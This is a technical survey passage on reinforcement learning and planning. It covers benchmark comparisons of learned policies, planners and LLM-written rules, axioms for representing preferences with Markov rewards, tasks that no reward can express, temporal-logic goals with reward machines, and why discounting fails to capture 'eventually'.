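Learned policies can now beat strong planners on some large problems. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) used Q-learning with a reward of −1 per decision. Before each decision, a short search uses the action definitions to list states a few steps ahead, and the policy picks one. In training, the learner also treats failed runs as successes at whatever they did achieve, which makes the reward less sparse. The policy solved 668 of the 900 test problems from a 2023 planning competition, while LAMA, a common baseline planner, solved 586. Without the short search, a learned policy solved 519.

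*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on the same problems, but the policies were not learned by maximising reward. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a set of rules for each domain and revised it whenever a checker found a problem the rules failed to solve. Some rules mark choices that the program may have to undo. Each domain in the table has 90 problems.

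| Domain | Reinforcement learning with short search | LAMA | Rules written by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 57 | 90 |
| Spanner | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Childsnack | 64 | 36 | 90 |
| Transport | 86 | 72 | 90 |
| Ferry | 80 | 74 | 90 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Satellite | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 67 | 78 | 90 |
| Floortile | 0 | 15 | 90 |
| Sokoban | 13 | 44 | 40 |

Reinforcement learning does best when a simple strategy works for any number of objects. In Blocksworld, for example, the learner trained on problems with at most 20 blocks, and the largest test problem has 488. A planner has to search an enormous number of possibilities in a problem that size, while the learned policy repeats a pattern. The planner LAMA does better than the learner in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where one wrong push can make the goal unreachable and the right push depends on the whole layout.

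The written rules solved every Floortile problem, so a general strategy seems to exist, but reinforcement learning didn't find it. Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues blame a weak training signal, because success in Floortile requires a precise sequence of actions and failed runs seldom contain useful examples. Reinforcement learning also fell short in Rovers, where the rules again solved every problem. Graph neural networks are known to have trouble in that domain because of limits on what they can express.

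In Sokoban, by contrast, the obstacle is the difficulty of the problem itself. Drexler and colleagues prove that rules of their kind cannot solve every solvable Sokoban problem unless NP = PSPACE, even if the program can undo choices. On a second set of benchmarks, the best planner solved 27 of 30 Sokoban problems and the rules solved 3. Planners also solved more problems in the card game Freecell, 30 to the rules' 10. Over both sets, however, the rules solved 1,709 of 1,890 problems and the best planner solved 1,398.

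Learning can still help with puzzles like Sokoban if it guides a search. A standard learner moves from its current state to a neighbouring one, so a bad move can waste the rest of the run. Best-first search can return at once to a more promising state, but it needs a model to do so. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner used such a search both to train a network and to apply it. On 1,000 small Sokoban problems, the network solved 681 alone and all 1,000 with search. The guided search examined an average of 207 states per problem, compared with 3,150 for the planner LAMA.

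Examining fewer states doesn't always save time, because evaluating a network is slow. Both approaches solved all 200 problems from PushWorld, a similar puzzle, but the learned search averaged 273 seconds and LAMA averaged 2. DQN and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that do not use a model, solved only 20 and 11 of them.

General-purpose language models have also become competitive planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models that were given the action definitions as text. In its updated results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems, against 234 for the best planner. Gemini did best in repetitive domains such as Childsnack and Spanner, and clearly worse than the planner in Rovers and Sokoban. These tests accepted any valid plan. Planners that can prove optimality still have a decisive advantage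 when the plan must be the shortest possible.

Planners also have the advantage in a new domain, because they can start as soon as someone has written the action definitions. A reinforcement learner needs hours of training first, which is worthwhile only if many similar problems will follow. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) aims to avoid retraining for each domain by giving a network the action definitions as input and training it to imitate a planner's solutions. The network solved 58.3% of test problems from the domains it had trained on and 22.6% from new domains. Choosing actions at random solved 3.3% of the problems from the new domains.

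## Which preferences a reward can represent exactly

A designer can write a reward that matches the goal of a delivery or a game of chess, and the hard part is finding the plan. Some other goals have no matching reward. For goals expressed as preferences, researchers have worked out which ones a reward can match. The question is harder than two easy constructions make it seem.

### Two constructions that prove too little

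The first construction rewards the agent for following a policy the designer has chosen. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the reward hypothesis is true if a goal is just a desired deterministic policy. But the designer must already know that policy, as with the reward for taking the prescribed door in each room.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a subtler version. Write U\*(s) for the designer's true utility of acting optimally from state s, and U\*(s, a) for the utility of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Then for any discount factor below 1, the reward

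R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U\*(s′)

makes the optimal value of every state equal to its true optimal utility. But to compute this reward, the designer has to know how good each action is when perfect play follows it, which amounts to having solved the problem. Pitis also warns that the reward may put suboptimal policies in the wrong order.

The second construction doesn't require the designer to know the plan. Suppose the designer's preferences give each history h a utility u(h), and rank uncertain prospects by their expected utility. Write h·t for the history h followed by one more step t. The reward for that step can then be

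r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

The rewards telescope, as they did with shaping, so their sum over a run is the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially for every such preference.

However, this reward depends on everything that has happened so far, so the agent needs a complete memory of the run. The reward also does little to help the agent find a plan. The Bellman equation saves work when many histories lead to the same state and can share one value, but here every history is a separate state. Each of the five rooms in the robot's house has two doors, so if the robot makes 20 moves without stopping at the workshop, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories. The robot can't apply what it learns about one history to the others unless it has some further reason to treat them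 as similar.

Bowling and colleagues have a more basic objection to identifying a goal with a policy. If the goal specifies the behaviour, the agent has nothing left to work out, which is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's idea of intelligence as the computation needed to achieve goals. They therefore define goals as preferences over what happens, and ask when a Markov reward can represent them.

### The four axioms of expected utility

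In this framework, a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A policy in a given environment produces a probability distribution over histories, so a goal must be a ranking of these distributions. A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good. One policy is at least as good as another if its distribution is at least as good at every run length beyond some point.

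The first four axioms come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) | You prefer an apple, prefer a banana, or like them equally, but you can't have no view |
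| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | If you prefer delivery today to tomorrow, and tomorrow to next week, you prefer today to next week |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p between 0 and 1 | If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer "apple if heads, chocolate if tails" to "banana if heads, chocolate if tails" |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, some p makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B | Some gamble between delivery today and losing the parcel is exactly as good as certain delivery tomorrow |

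Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all the lotteries correctly. Continuity makes it possible to measure the utilities. We can give delivery today a utility of 1 and losing the parcel a utility of 0. If a 95% chance of delivery today and a 5% chance of loss is exactly as good as certain delivery tomorrow, then delivery tomorrow has a utility of 0.95. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so the utilities are unique only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

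These axioms exclude some objectives that planners use. Ranking plans by their probability of success and using cost only to break ties, as in the Everest example, violates continuity. The climbers prefer a cheap ascent to an expensive one, and either to death. Continuity then requires that some gamble between a cheap ascent and death be exactly as good as a certain expensive ascent. No such gamble exists, because any risk of death makes the gamble worse than the expensive ascent, and without that risk it is better. Risk aversion and limits on average cost can also conflict with the axioms.

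### A fifth axiom for Markov rewards

The four axioms give each history a utility, so the reward they yield may depend on the whole history. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It is easiest to understand when γ = 1.

Suppose a coin decides whether a robot fetches a parcel (h₁) or waters the plants (h₂). The robot also has to spend one step recharging (t) before one of these errands, and the designer can choose which. The axiom requires the designer not to mind:

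½(t·h₁) + ½h₂ ~ ½h₁ + ½(t·h₂).

In both lotteries, the robot has an even chance of doing each errand and an even chance of recharging. The lotteries differ only in which errand the recharging delays. A designer who wants the parcel quickly but doesn't care when the plants get their water violates the axiom with γ = 1.

For other values of γ, the axiom adjusts the probabilities. With p = 1/(1 + γ(t)), it requires

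p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A.

In terms of utilities, this is the same as

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier step may shrink the differences in value between its possible continuations, but it must shrink them all by the same factor and cannot reverse any of them.

The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ, between 0 and 1 for each step, such that

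u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with the utility of the empty history set to 0. The proof is short. Apply the previous equation with A as any history h and B as the empty history. It becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), and we can call u(t) the reward r(t). In the other direction, if the theorem's equation holds for two histories, subtracting one from the other cancels r(t) and gives the axiom back.

The reward and the discount depend only on the preferences, not on the environment, so the match holds in every environment with the same observations and actions. This is the strongest standard of a faithful recasting.

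The theorem also implies that preferences over short histories determine all the others. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs r and γ by comparing histories of at most two steps. For example, if doing something once has a utility of 1 and doing it twice has a utility of 1.9, its discount is 0.9. This makes the reward easier to construct, but a goal can't satisfy the axioms if longer histories matter in some way that can't be inferred from shorter ones.

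### Discounts that vary from step to step

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the same discount factor for every step, but the theorem allows a different one for each. The utility is the undiscounted sum of rewards if γ(t) is always 1, and the usual discounted return if it is always 0.9. Rewards after a step with γ(t) = 0 don't count, so setting γ to 0 for the step into the workshop has the same effect as ending the run there.

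Pitis gives an example of preferences that no fixed discount factor can represent. A walker follows one of three parallel paths along a cliff forever. The high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Suppose the utilities of jumping are as follows.

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
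| From the middle path, walk one step and then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump to the middle and then at once to the low path | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step and then do the same | 60 |

With γ = 0.9, the first two rows require the reward for a step along the middle path to be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying there for ever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. A step along the high path must have a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there is worth −30. The recasting thus ranks the high path below the middle one, although the designer prefers the high path by 50. Changing γ doesn't help, because the high path is worth exactly 10 less than the middle path for every fixed γ below 1.

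Letting the discount vary solves the problem. A step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a discount of 7/8, and a step along the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of ½. Staying on the high path for ever is then worth 25/(1 − ½) = 50, and walking one step before jumping is worth 25 + ½ × 70 = 60, as required.

Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) had already derived this form of utility with discounts of at most 1. Pitis derived it from seven axioms that allow some discounts to exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplified the approach by adding a single axiom to the original four. They considered several candidates for this axiom, each giving the utility more structure than the last.

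| Axiom added to the first four | What it requires | Form of the utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | One number per history |
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't affect which of two futures is better | A reward and a positive multiplier for each step |
| Additivity | The past doesn't affect how much better one future is than another | A reward for each step, with no multiplier |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states matter | φ(final state) − φ(starting state) |

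Memorylessness is nearly the same as temporal γ-indifference, except that it allows a multiplier greater than 1. Additivity corresponds to γ = 1. Path-obliviousness suits chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics or diving, where judges score the performance. A path-oblivious utility has the same form as the total of undiscounted shaping rewards.

Memorylessness alone allows the multiplier on future reward to vary between transitions, so an agent can have Markovian preferences that the ordinary sum of rewards can't represent. Pitis remarks that no study had directly justified the standard MDP from axioms as a general model of rationality. The MDP's fixed discount is a convenience, and Bowling and colleagues' theorem justifies it only if the designer's preferences happen to have that form.

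### The agent's goal and the designer's

So far, the reward has depended only on what the agent observes and does. But the goal usually belongs to a designer, who may observe more. For example, the designer can read the label on a parcel and see that the robot has picked up the wrong one, while the robot sees only a brown box.

Bowling and colleagues handle this case by applying the axioms to the designer's histories. The reward then depends on the designer's latest observation, and the designer discounts the reward before sending it to the agent. An agent with a standard interface can receive this reward even if it couldn't have computed the reward itself. The designer's observations may also include a record of past events, so the reward can depend on those events and still be Markov from the designer's point of view. But the theorem guarantees only that the signal ranks policies correctly,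 so an agent that can't tell the parcels apart may still be unable to find a good policy.

### Tasks as sets and orderings of policies

Abel and colleagues start from behaviour in a known environment instead of preferences over histories. A designer can state a task in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all have a higher value than the rest
- a partial ordering of policies, for example into great, good and dangerous ones, with no view on others
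- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

An ordering of trajectories could express a preference that the robot reach its goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reach a halfway point within twenty. A Markov reward captures a task if the resulting policy values, or trajectory returns, agree with all the task's comparisons. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can capture in certain environments.

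The occupancy measure helps to explain why. It is the expected discounted number of times that a policy π takes each action in each state:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where the sum starts at t = 0. The value of the policy from the start is then

V = Σ R(s, a) · ρ(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. (If the reward also depends on the next state, R(s, a) is its average.) For example, with γ = 0.9, the robot's route through the study uses three doors once each, with occupancies of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. At −1 per attempt, its value is −2.71. The route past the sticking door has an occupancy of 1 for entering the kitchen and 2.25 for pushing, which gives −3.25. Raising the charge for entering the kitchen from 1 to 10 lowers this by 9 × 1, to −12.25.

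The occupancies depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so value is linear in the reward. It is also linear in the occupancy measure. This linearity limits how a reward can order policies, because policies that take the same actions in the same states have related values.

### Sweeping one room and mopping the other

Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between two rooms for ever, and on each visit it can either sweep or mop. The designer wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, but doesn't mind which is which. This is a version of an example from Abel and colleagues, in which the agent has to choose a different action in each of two states.

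Let V₁₂ be the value of sweeping the first room and mopping the second, and so on for the other three policies. The robot is in the first room at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, whatever it does there. The occupancies of the two rooms are therefore 1/(1 − γ²) and γ/(1 − γ²) under every policy, and

V₁₂ = [R(first room, sweep) + γR(second room, mop)] / (1 − γ²).

The other values have the same form. If we add up V₁₁ and V₂₂, each of the four rewards appears once, with the same weight as when we add up V₁₂ and V₂₁. So

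V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁.

The designer wants both values on the right to be higher than both values on the left, but no Markov reward can achieve this, because the right-hand sum would then be larger.

The task becomes expressible if the designer only wants to rule out mopping both rooms. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for mopping gives V₁₁ = 10, V₁₂ = 5.26, V₂₁ = 4.74 and V₂₂ = 0, so the three acceptable policies all rank above the bad one. If the designer also requires these three policies to be equally good, no reward works, because when V₁₁ = V₁₂ = V₂₁, the equation forces V₂₂ to have the same value.

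Such tasks fail for a more general reason. From any policy in an MDP, we can reach an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. If we start from an acceptable policy, every policy along the way must also be acceptable. The acceptable policies must therefore form a connected set, in which single changes lead from any one to any other. "Sweep, then mop" and "mop, then sweep" differ in both rooms, and changing the action in only one room gives an unacceptable policy.

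The same argument applies to an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, where the state is its position. Each of the four acceptable policies (always north, always south, always east and always west) is easy to reward on its own. But changing "always north" to "always east" one square at a time produces policies that go north from some squares and east from others. So no Markov reward can rank all four acceptable policies above every other policy.

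### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Because value is linear in the reward, a computer can check whether a task is expressible. Abel and colleagues treat the rewards R(s, a) as unknowns and write each comparison between a better policy i and a worse policy j as

Σ R(s, a)ρᵢ(s, a) ≥ Σ R(s, a)ρⱼ(s, a) + ε.

The occupancies are known numbers, so this is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Its solution is the set of rewards that makes the margin ε as large as possible. The rewards need fixed limits, since otherwise doubling them would double the margin. If the largest margin is positive, these rewards capture the task; otherwise, no reward does. In the cleaning example, adding the comparisons V₁₂ ≥ V₁₁ + ε and V₂₁ ≥ V₂₂ + ε and using the equation for the sums gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the margin can't be positive.

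For a set of acceptable policies, the program only needs to include the bad policies that differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one state, since any path of improvements from a worse policy to an acceptable one has to pass through one of these policies. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but a task with one acceptable policy needs only eight comparisons. The rewards must be able to take any value, however. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem in which the reward can take only finitely many values is NP-hard.

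The program is of limited use for designing rewards, because the designer has to supply both a model of the environment and the acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues tested one of its rewards on the grid with a good and a bad exit, using two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones. Beside the bad exit, these policies move at right angles to the safe direction of travel or into a wall, and rely on slips to make progress. A Q-learner with the designed reward soon matched one of the two policies, while the usual reward of +1 and −1 led to slightly different behaviour. The researchers call this unsurprising, given how much knowledge the list of acceptable policies contains.

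The program is more useful for measuring how often no reward can capture a set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each setting, usually in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could capture each set. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

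In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. A smaller share was expressible when more policies were acceptable and when the policies were more spread out, as the connectedness argument would suggest. Many more tasks were inexpressible when the acceptable policies had to be equally good than when they only had to beat the others. The researchers caution that these trends may not hold in other environments. Random sets of policies are also unlikely to resemble the tasks people want done, so the experiment shows that failures occur outside contrived examples but not how common they are in practice.

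### Faulty goals or excessive axioms?

When a goal violates an axiom, one can conclude either that the goal is defective or that the axiom is too strict. The right conclusion seems to differ from case to case.

Abel and colleagues' other main example is probably a defective goal. Suppose a robot stays in the first room for ever, and the designer requires that it would have swept the second room if it had gone there. A robot that also stays in the first room but would have mopped the second has the same occupancy measure, so no reward can rank it lower. Bowling and colleagues exclude this requirement because it distinguishes between policies that produce the same histories, and one of Pitis's axioms also rules it out. If the designer is worried that someone might push the robot into the second room, the model should include that event with positive probability. The two policies then have different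 occupancies, so a reward can rank one above the other. The objection remains only for a designer who cares about unrealised behaviour for its own sake.

Wanting one room swept and the other mopped is sensible, but it violates the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. After the robot has swept the first room, mopping the second is better than sweeping it. After it has mopped the first room, sweeping the second is better, and the axiom forbids this reversal. If the state also recorded what the robot did in the last room, a Markov reward could be higher for doing something different in the next. The violation therefore comes from a state description that omits something relevant to the goal. Calling the axiom a requirement of rationality would be misleading, because the same wish can violate it under one description and satisfy it under another.

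*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) also defines goals as preferences over distributions of experiences, but it derives the states from the goal instead of fixing them in advance. If you only want to walk to the park, all routes there are equivalent, but if you also want a coffee on the way, you have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't.

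Completeness is harder to defend because adding information to the state doesn't help. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* takes up the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some values, such as happiness and justice, may be incomparable, and adds the everyday example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which may have no common measure. Robert Aumann, who developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026).

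Giving two options the same reward treats them as equally good, which is a much stronger commitment than having no view about which is better. If a just outcome and a merciful one are exactly equal, any improvement to the just one, however small, should make it the better choice. Someone who finds the two incomparable may still be undecided after the improvement. Single numbers cannot represent this, because adding any positive amount to one of two equal numbers makes it larger than the other.

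Another reply, that a designer can't avoid making the comparison because the agent has to do something, shows only that the agent needs some way to choose, not that the choice expresses a preference. With Abel and colleagues' partial orderings, a designer can leave pairs of policies unranked, and the linear program then finds a reward that respects the rankings given. That reward also ranks the remaining pairs, in a way nobody chose. This does no harm if the designer doesn't care how they are ranked, but if the designer finds them incomparable, the agent will trade the values involved against each other at an arbitrary rate.

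The usual way of collecting preferences can hide this problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises datasets in which people must choose between two alternatives and can't answer that they are incomparable. A reward learned from such data will appear to rest on complete preferences because people had no way to report incomplete ones. Forced choices can also make a fully rational person look inconsistent.

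A less convincing argument against completeness comes from evolution. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better, and that organisms aim to persist and reproduce without optimising any fixed objective. It concludes that no scalar reward can represent their goal. But even if grass and grasshoppers can't be ranked against each other, a grasshopper's own preferences may be complete. The aim of surviving also gives a complete ranking, which puts survival above death and leaves many outcomes tied.

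Bowling and colleagues consider a different objection, that people often violate the axioms in psychological experiments. They answer that a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour in pursuing it. A person can want to arrive on time and still misjudge the odds of missing a train. This is a good reply to evidence about mistakes, but it doesn't help with incomparable values, where the difficulty lies in the goal itself.

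Without the completeness axiom, representing preferences may require a family of utility functions instead of one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that without continuity, preferences that are complete, transitive, independent and memoryless correspond to lists of rewards in which earlier entries take absolute priority. No single replacement for Markov rewards can express every task. Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines, linear temporal logic and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the other two can't.

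### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from rules for adding up rewards over time, averaging over chance outcomes and ranking policies by the resulting values.

On this view, two rewards have the same meaning if they produce the same preferences, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the preferences unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, although it can make learning much faster. People can likewise find one wording of the same goal easier to act on than another. Someone who wants to eat out less might do better to aim to cook at home more, because it is easier to start planning from a single dish than from all the restaurants to avoid.

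Abel and Ho also explain why it is useful to represent a goal separately from the behaviour that achieves it. Suppose a rat wants a large piece of cheese straight ahead and a small piece on the left, and on another occasion wants the large piece and a small one on the right. Each time, it must take a detour to collect both pieces. If we average the two routes, the rat walks straight to the large piece and misses both small ones. If we combine the goals before planning, it collects all three. A reward given only for following a particular policy has little of this flexibility, because it specifies the route rather than the goal.

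The choice of notation for goals is partly practical. In Abel and Ho's survey of goal languages, the logical goals of classical planning express no more than Markov rewards do, but designers can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Temporal logic can express more, including conditions on time. Average rewards can also express more than discounted Markov rewards, but are harder to compute with. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that preferences are only one way to describe what someone wants. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues gives an exact translation between preferences and rewards, but does not establish whether every goal can be stated in either form.

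## Goals about the order and recurrence of events

A car's current state doesn't show whether it has met the goal of stopping for petrol exactly once, because a car on the road looks the same whether it has stopped never, once or five times. A single state also can't show that a robot collected a parcel before making a delivery, or that it will patrol two rooms for ever. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a care robot with several such goals, including making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours and visiting the rooms of a ward in a given order. A reward can represent many of these goals, but only if the designer adds memory to the state, and often only if the agent maximises something other than a discounted sum.

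### A language for sequences of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Computer scientists first used it to specify how programs should behave. Its formulas combine propositions, which are true or false at each step, with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four operators for time.

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X a | a holds at the next step | X kitchen: be in the kitchen one step from now |
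| F a | a holds now or at some later step | F workshop: reach the workshop eventually |
| G a | a holds now and at every later step | G ¬pit: never fall into the pit |
| a U b | b holds at some step, and a holds at every step before that | ¬deliver U collect: collect at some point, and don't deliver before then |

Designers can nest the operators. G F kitchen means that however long the robot has been running, it will be in the kitchen again, so it visits infinitely often. The patrol is G F kitchen ∧ G F study. Swapping the operators gives F G upright, which means that a pendulum eventually stays upright for good. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use this formula to express a standard control task. If p stands for arriving at the petrol station, "exactly once" is

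¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p).

In words, the car arrives at some step, has not arrived before, and never arrives again.

A formula is true or false of a complete run, so it can't express that one successful run is better than another. When outcomes are random, the goal is to maximise the probability that the run satisfies the formula. For the formula F workshop, this is the probability of ever reaching the workshop.

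### Why a Markov reward cannot express "exactly once"

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) uses the petrol station to show that Markov rewards can't represent every LTL goal. The example has two states, the road and the station, and no randomness. From the road, the car can stay on the road or turn off to the station. From the station, it returns to the road.

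Because the run never ends, they score a policy by its limit-average reward, which is the expected value of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t) / t

as t grows without limit. They require every policy that maximises this average to be best for the goal. Without the word "every", a reward of 0 for everything would pass, because all policies would then be optimal.

Let c be the reward for each step of driving on. A car that visits the station exactly once receives c on every step except the two steps of its detour, which don't affect an average over infinitely many steps. Its average is therefore c, the same as that of a car that never visits the station. So if visiting once maximises the average, never visiting does too, and the reward fails the requirement. For example, if c = 1 and each step of the detour brings 100, a car that makes one early detour averages 1.198 after a thousand steps, 1.0002 after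 a million and exactly 1 in the limit.

Discounting doesn't make a Markov reward work here, because a finite discounted MDP always has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state. On the road, such a policy either drives on every time, so the car never gets petrol, or turns off every time, so it keeps going back. The car has to act differently on the road before and after its visit, which it can't do if the state records only that it is on the road.

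### A reward with a memory

A reward machine is a finite automaton that runs alongside the environment and issues rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of machine states, a starting state u₀, a rule for moving between machine states when certain events occur, and a rule for the reward in each machine state. A labelling function detects the events. In the petrol example, the only event is arriving at the station, and three machine states are enough.

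| Machine state | Visits so far | If the car arrives at the station | On any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | None | Move to u₁, reward 0 | Stay in u₀, reward 0 |
| u₁ | One | Move to u₂, reward 0 | Stay in u₁, reward 1 |
| u₂ | Two or more | Stay in u₂, reward 0 | Stay in u₂, reward 0 |

If the car never visits the station, the machine stays in u₀ and the average is 0. If it visits exactly once, the machine stays in u₁ from then on, and the average is 1 however late the visit was. A second visit moves the machine to u₂ for good, and the average falls to 0. Each run therefore has an average of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the formula. This is true for every policy and all transition probabilities, so the machine meets the strongest standard of a faithful recasting.

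We can solve the problem with ordinary algorithms by combining the machine and the MDP into a product. Its states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is P(s′ | s, a) if the machine moves from u to u′ on that step, and 0 otherwise. Here there are six pairs, and five can occur. The car starts in (road, u₀), goes to (station, u₁) and returns to (road, u₁). If it turns off again, it moves to (station, u₂) and then (road, u₂). The pair (station, u₀) can't occur, because arriving at the station always moves the machine out of u₀.

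In the product, the reward depends only on the current step, so it is Markov again. A policy with one action per state is now enough. It turns off in (road, u₀) and drives on in (road, u₁). A learner doesn't need the transition probabilities to use the product, because it can act in the real environment and update the machine after each step.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also give the learner the machine's rules as well as its rewards. In one of their tasks, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The rules divide this task into two stages, and the learner can use them to calculate the reward each step would have produced in the other machine states. It can therefore learn about both stages from the same step.

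### The price of remembering

The product is an example of state augmentation, which adds a record of relevant history to the state so that a Markov reward can depend on it. The smallest possible record is a single bit. For example, if only the first arrival at a goal earns a reward, the state has to include whether the agent has already arrived. Thiébaux and colleagues show how this turns a two-state problem into a four-state one.

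A reward machine sorts histories into a finite number of groups, three in the petrol example, so it doesn't need a separate state for every history. But the number of groups can still be large, because each yes-or-no fact in the record can double it. Suppose a robot has to visit ten rooms. If the order is fixed, the record only has to include the number of rooms completed, from 0 to 10, which makes 110 combinations of progress and position. Allowing any order makes the goal less demanding, but the record then has to include which rooms the robot has visited. There are 2¹⁰ possible sets of visited rooms, which makes 10,240 combinations.

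Writing the record by hand is difficult, so planning researchers have automated it since the 1990s. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a trade-off between the effort of translating a problem into an MDP and the size of that MDP. A method from 1996 needs a lot of computation to produce the smallest possible MDP, while one from 1997 is fast but adds more history than necessary. Their own method builds the record while searching for a plan, and only for the parts of the problem that the search explores.

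Even with automation, someone has to write the formula, and the robot has to be able to detect the events in it. A care robot that can't detect whether the patient swallowed the pill can't keep the right record, however good the formula is. Reward machines also can't count without limit, because their record is finite. No reward machine can represent the goal of visiting the kitchen exactly as often as the study in a run of any length, although one can if the number of visits has a known maximum.

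### Why discounting cannot capture "eventually"

Even when the agent has memory, discounting can still favour quick but risky routes, including for the simple goal F workshop. Suppose a robot can either take a shortcut, which leads to the workshop in one step with probability 0.99 and otherwise into a pit, or keep pushing a stiff door, which is certain to open eventually. The door is better for the goal because the robot then reaches the workshop with probability 1.

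With a reward of 1 for arriving, the shortcut has an expected return of 0.99 whatever the discount factor. If each push opens the door with probability q, the expected return of pushing is

q + γq(1 − q) + γ²q(1 − q)² + … = q / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

The robot chooses the door only if this is greater than 0.99.

| Chance that a push opens the door | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
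| 1 in 10 | 0.917 | 0.9991 | 0.99991 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.9901 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |

Raising γ corrects the choice for any particular door, but for every γ below 1 there is a stiffer door for which the robot still takes the shortcut.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no other discounted reward avoids this problem, even one that depends on the whole history. In the example, their proof starts with a door that never opens and a perfectly safe shortcut, so the reward must give the shortcut a higher return by some margin. Because of discounting, nearly all of the return comes from the first t steps, for some t that depends on γ and the margin. If the door is then changed to open so rarely that it almost certainly stays shut for those t steps, and the shortcut is given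 a tiny risk of failure, neither return changes much and the shortcut still has the higher one. But only the door now leads to the workshop with probability 1. A similar proof covers safety goals such as G ¬pit.

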